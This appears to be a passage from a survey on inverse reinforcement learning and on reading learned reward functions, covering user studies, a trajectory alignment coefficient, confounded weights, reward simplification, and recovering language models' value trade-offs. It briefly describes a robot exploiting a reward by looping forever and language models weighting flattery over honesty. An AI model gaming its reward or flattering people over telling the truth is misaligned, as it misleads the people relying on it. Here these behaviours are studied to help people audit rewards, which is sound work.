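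For comparison, the researchers also made maps that grouped squares by row or column, which gave more distortion for the same complexity. They tested two grids, one with random rewards and one in which the reward fell steadily with distance from a peak. In another task, participants collected coloured samples whose value depended on how blue they were, either smoothly or in steps. After exclusions, 45 people remained in each experiment. The table gives rank correlations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

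| Task | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Grid, single peak | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47* | not significant | 0.24 |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40* | not significant | 0.18 |

When the researchers pooled the two grids, the predicted best demonstration score fell from about 1 with no distortion to 0.58 with a distortion of 0.2. Each extra bit of complexity added 33.5 points to the workload, from a starting level of about 80.

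In the colour task, more accurate explanations helped people rank the colours but did not clearly help them choose routes. Sanneman and colleagues note that the colour maps were harder to read. The result fits Sanneman's distinction between knowing the weights and knowing the behaviour. Knowing the weights is easier, and a reviewer who can recite them may still not know what behaviour they produce.

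### Judging whether a reward is right

The tests so far used a reward that was correct by definition. A person checking a learned reward also has to decide whether it encourages the behaviour somebody wanted.

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that people can predict behaviour well in simple settings. Fifteen people, most of them with no training in AI, saw a table of scores for taking certain actions when certain facts were true. For example, a robot might get 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. There were six or seven facts and four or five actions, and every action had a predictable result. Participants then chose which of three videos matched the table. They got 41 of 45 answers right, compared with 42 of 45 when they saw a list of goals instead, but 80% found the rewards harder than the goals.

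Another 15 people did the reverse and wrote a reward table to produce the behaviour in a video. Only 47% of their tables were correct, so reading a reward seems to be easier than writing one. But choosing the right video from three is also easier than predicting behaviour without options. Rani and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to larger tasks or to actions with uncertain outcomes.

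People can misjudge even a reward made of three numbers, because its effect depends on how likely each outcome is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Each number looks sensible. But a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than it would get for staying parked, though most people would rather it stayed parked. Driving scores higher than parking at any crash rate below one in six.

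To make such mistakes visible, the researchers compare how a person and a reward rank the same set of behaviours. Without ties, their *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

The rank correlation coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The example has four behaviours: driving safely, staying parked, crashing, and driving with a 10% risk of a crash. These form six pairs. The person's ranking and the reward's ranking match on five pairs and differ only on whether the risky drive is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

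The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people who had done reinforcement learning research. In the task, an agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid with food and water in the corners. The agent's goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants saw two rewards at a time, each a weighted sum of hunger and thirst, and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recorded behaviours. To score the choices, the researchers trained agents on both rewards with three standard algorithms and checked which reward led to better performance.

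| Information | Better reward chosen |
|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot of the rankings | 95% |

With the rewards alone, more than half of the participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One complained that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six participants spent longer on the task without the coefficient but made worse choices.

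Participants always had the rewards, the expert's ranking and videos of the 12 behaviours, so the coefficient only gave them the result of a calculation they could have done themselves. However, the researchers had selected pairs of rewards that were easy to misjudge, and the "expert" ranked the behaviours by the same measure that defined success. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to collect.

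The coefficient can also miss faults that appear only after transfer. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours from a limited range of situations may not reveal that a reward is misaligned in other situations. If none of the ranked behaviours crosses a wet floor, the weight on wet floors cannot affect the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged when the behaviours share the same starting states, which prevents equivalent rewards from getting different scores. But in the corridor, the table that rewards progress by command would get a perfect score, even though it sends the robot away from the charger once a technician reverses the motor.

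Watching the robot may not help people correct a fault either. In one part of Merker and colleagues' study, participants watched the robot arm move according to its learned reward, then gave three more demonstrations. The learned reward worsened by 1.6% of the possible range, about as much as when participants gave demonstrations without guidance. It improved only when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

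The robot always named the right feature in this study, and the program treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature only in the condition where the robot named it. The result therefore shows that a readable feature name can help people repair a fault once it has been located, but it does not show that people can locate the fault themselves.

### Why readable weights can mislead

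Suppose the laptop is on the only table in every training room, so "near the laptop" and "near the table" always have the same value. The person dislikes passing the laptop, with a true weight of −10, and doesn't care about the table. As with "in cell 5" and "at the charger" in the corridor, only the sum of the two weights affects the fit, so the four rewards below fit the demonstrations equally well.

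| Weights (laptop, table) | Near both | Near a table with no laptop | Near a laptop on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 0) | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| (−5, −5) | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| (0, −10) | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| (5, −15) | −10 | −15 | 5 |

Someone who reads the last row would conclude that the person likes being near laptops. Nothing the robot does in the training rooms could disprove this, because it avoids the laptop there under all four rewards. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights rules out the last row, where the sum is 20, but doesn't distinguish between the other three, where it is 10 in each.

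The correlation does not have to be perfect to cause trouble. For maximum entropy IRL with two features and deterministic dynamics, the variance of an estimated weight after n demonstrations is approximately

1 / (n σ² (1 − ρ²)),

where σ² is the variance of that feature's totals across the model's routes and ρ is the correlation between the two features' totals. With ρ = 0.99, the variance is about 50 times as large as with uncorrelated features, so the same precision requires about 50 times as many demonstrations. The fit can look excellent long before then, because the demonstrations determine the combined effect of the two features much sooner.

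Weights on different scales are also hard to compare. Suppose a reward has a weight of −0.5 per step and −3 per cell near the laptop. If the available routes differ by up to 20 steps but by only one cell near the laptop, the steps can change the total by 10 and the laptop by only 3, even though the laptop's weight is six times as large. In a small room where the routes differ by two steps, the laptop matters more. Dividing each feature by its typical variation in training makes the weights easier to compare in the training environment, but the variation may be different in the next one.

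A small weight can also reflect the demonstrator's attention instead of their preferences. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a movement τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …),

where θᵢ is the true weight of feature i and βᵢ measures how carefully the person attended to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of the two. A person with θ = −0.2 who pays full attention (β = 1) behaves exactly like one with θ = −2 who pays a tenth as much (β = 0.1). An IRL program that assumes full attention reports −0.2 for both. In the two-state example with environments that were too alike, even the sign of a correct feature's weight was uncertain.

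A list of weights would be less likely to mislead readers if it included the range of values that fit the demonstrations. The laptop weight would then appear as undetermined instead of as a precise −5. The range for the sum of the laptop and table weights would be narrow, so readers could see that the two features are hard to separate.

### Inspecting a trained network

Researchers can probe a learned reward network with chosen inputs. A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input that affect the output most. A program can make one by hiding one patch of an image at a time and measuring how much the reward changes. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps and hand-built test inputs. They found that learned rewards often relied on accidental details of the training environment, and that the maps often highlighted irrelevant changes in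 the reward.

A map describes the network only around one input. In the reaching task of Tien and colleagues, the small learned bonus for speed would probably not have stood out in maps of the recorded movements. A hand-built input with the arm spinning very fast would have exposed the bonus, but only if someone had thought to test it. A pair of hand-built inputs could also show whether the reward would rise or fall if an object moved closer, which a map doesn't show.

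Potential shaping is one way to change a reward without changing which policies are optimal, at least while the dynamics stay the same. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), Jenner and Gleave therefore rewrite a learned reward as a simpler equivalent one before plotting it. They found that the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand.

The corridor shows both the benefit and a danger. The shaped reward is a table with 15 entries, one for each of three commands in five cells. None of the entries is zero, and they have 11 different values. Two other tables lead to the same best behaviour in the original corridor and are much easier to read:

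- Every command in cell 5 scores 1, and everything else scores 0.
- "Right" in cell 4 scores 9, "left" in cell 5 scores −9, and everything else scores 0.

The table with three ones rewards the robot for being at the charger. The table with two nonzero entries rewards it for arriving and penalises it for leaving. The reward for arriving is nine, which is the value of all the later rewards at the charger.

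After the technician reverses the motor, the table with three ones still leads the robot to the charger, but the table with two nonzero entries does not. With the second table, the robot presses "left" in cell 3 to reach cell 4, presses "right" there to collect 9, and lands back in cell 3. It can repeat this forever. A program that looks for the table with the fewest nonzero entries would therefore choose the reward that is simplest to read, but that reward fails once the motor is reversed.

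An engineer who approves a plot of a simplified reward should also use that reward in the robot. Otherwise, the robot uses a reward table the engineer hasn't checked, which may produce different behavior under new dynamics. As before, storing rewards by the cell the robot reaches, instead of by command, avoids this problem.

### Recovering the goals of language models

Developers often use a reward learned from human judgments to train language models to produce answers that people prefer. The trained model may differ from what they intended, so some researchers treat it as the expert in an IRL problem and try to infer the objective it learned.

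In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) recovered rewards from models that had learned to avoid toxic text. The best recovered reward agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. New models trained with recovered rewards did about as well as the originals on toxicity tests, or better. But different rewards could explain the same outputs, and the recovered reward was itself a neural network. These tests show that such a reward can be useful, but they don't show which properties of a text it favours. *IR³* also looks for such properties in the objective it reconstructs.

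Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, started from named features instead. They used a model of polite speech that cognitive scientists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker has privately given it between one and five stars. The language model chooses one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The probability of a reply u is proportional to

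exp(α [ω₁U_information(u) + ω₂U_social(u) + ω₃U_presentation(u)]).

The information score is high if a listener could infer the true number of stars from the reply. The social score is the number of stars the listener would infer, so flattering replies score higher. The presentation score is high if the listener would infer the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights ω determine how much each score matters, and α measures how consistently the speaker chooses the best reply. The model is the maximum entropy formula with three hand-made features.

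The researchers fitted the weights to replies from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models available in 2025. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on the listener's feelings. To check whether the names fit the weights, the researchers also instructed the models to be informative, to be kind, or to balance both. The weights moved in the expected directions, and moved more than when people received the same instructions. This is better evidence that the names fit than a good prediction score would be, because the matching weight changed when the researchers changed the goal.

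The mean squared error in predicting replies not used for fitting was 0.03 with the fitted weights and 0.06 with random ones. Random weights are easy to beat, so this does not show that information, kindness and presentation are the right three things to score. If a model had some other goal, such as avoiding negative words, the fit could represent it only through the weights on those three scores. The same kind of error occurred with the robot arm that had no feature for distance from people.

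Readable weights also helped track how a model changed during training. Murthy and colleagues trained eight open models, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback, and two training algorithms. They expected one feedback set, designed to promote truthfulness and following instructions, to increase the weight on information more than the other did. Instead, the starting model seemed to affect the weights more than either the feedback or the algorithm, and the weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Developers could use the weights to check whether changing only the feedback had made a model more candid, at least in replies about cakes, poems and presentations.
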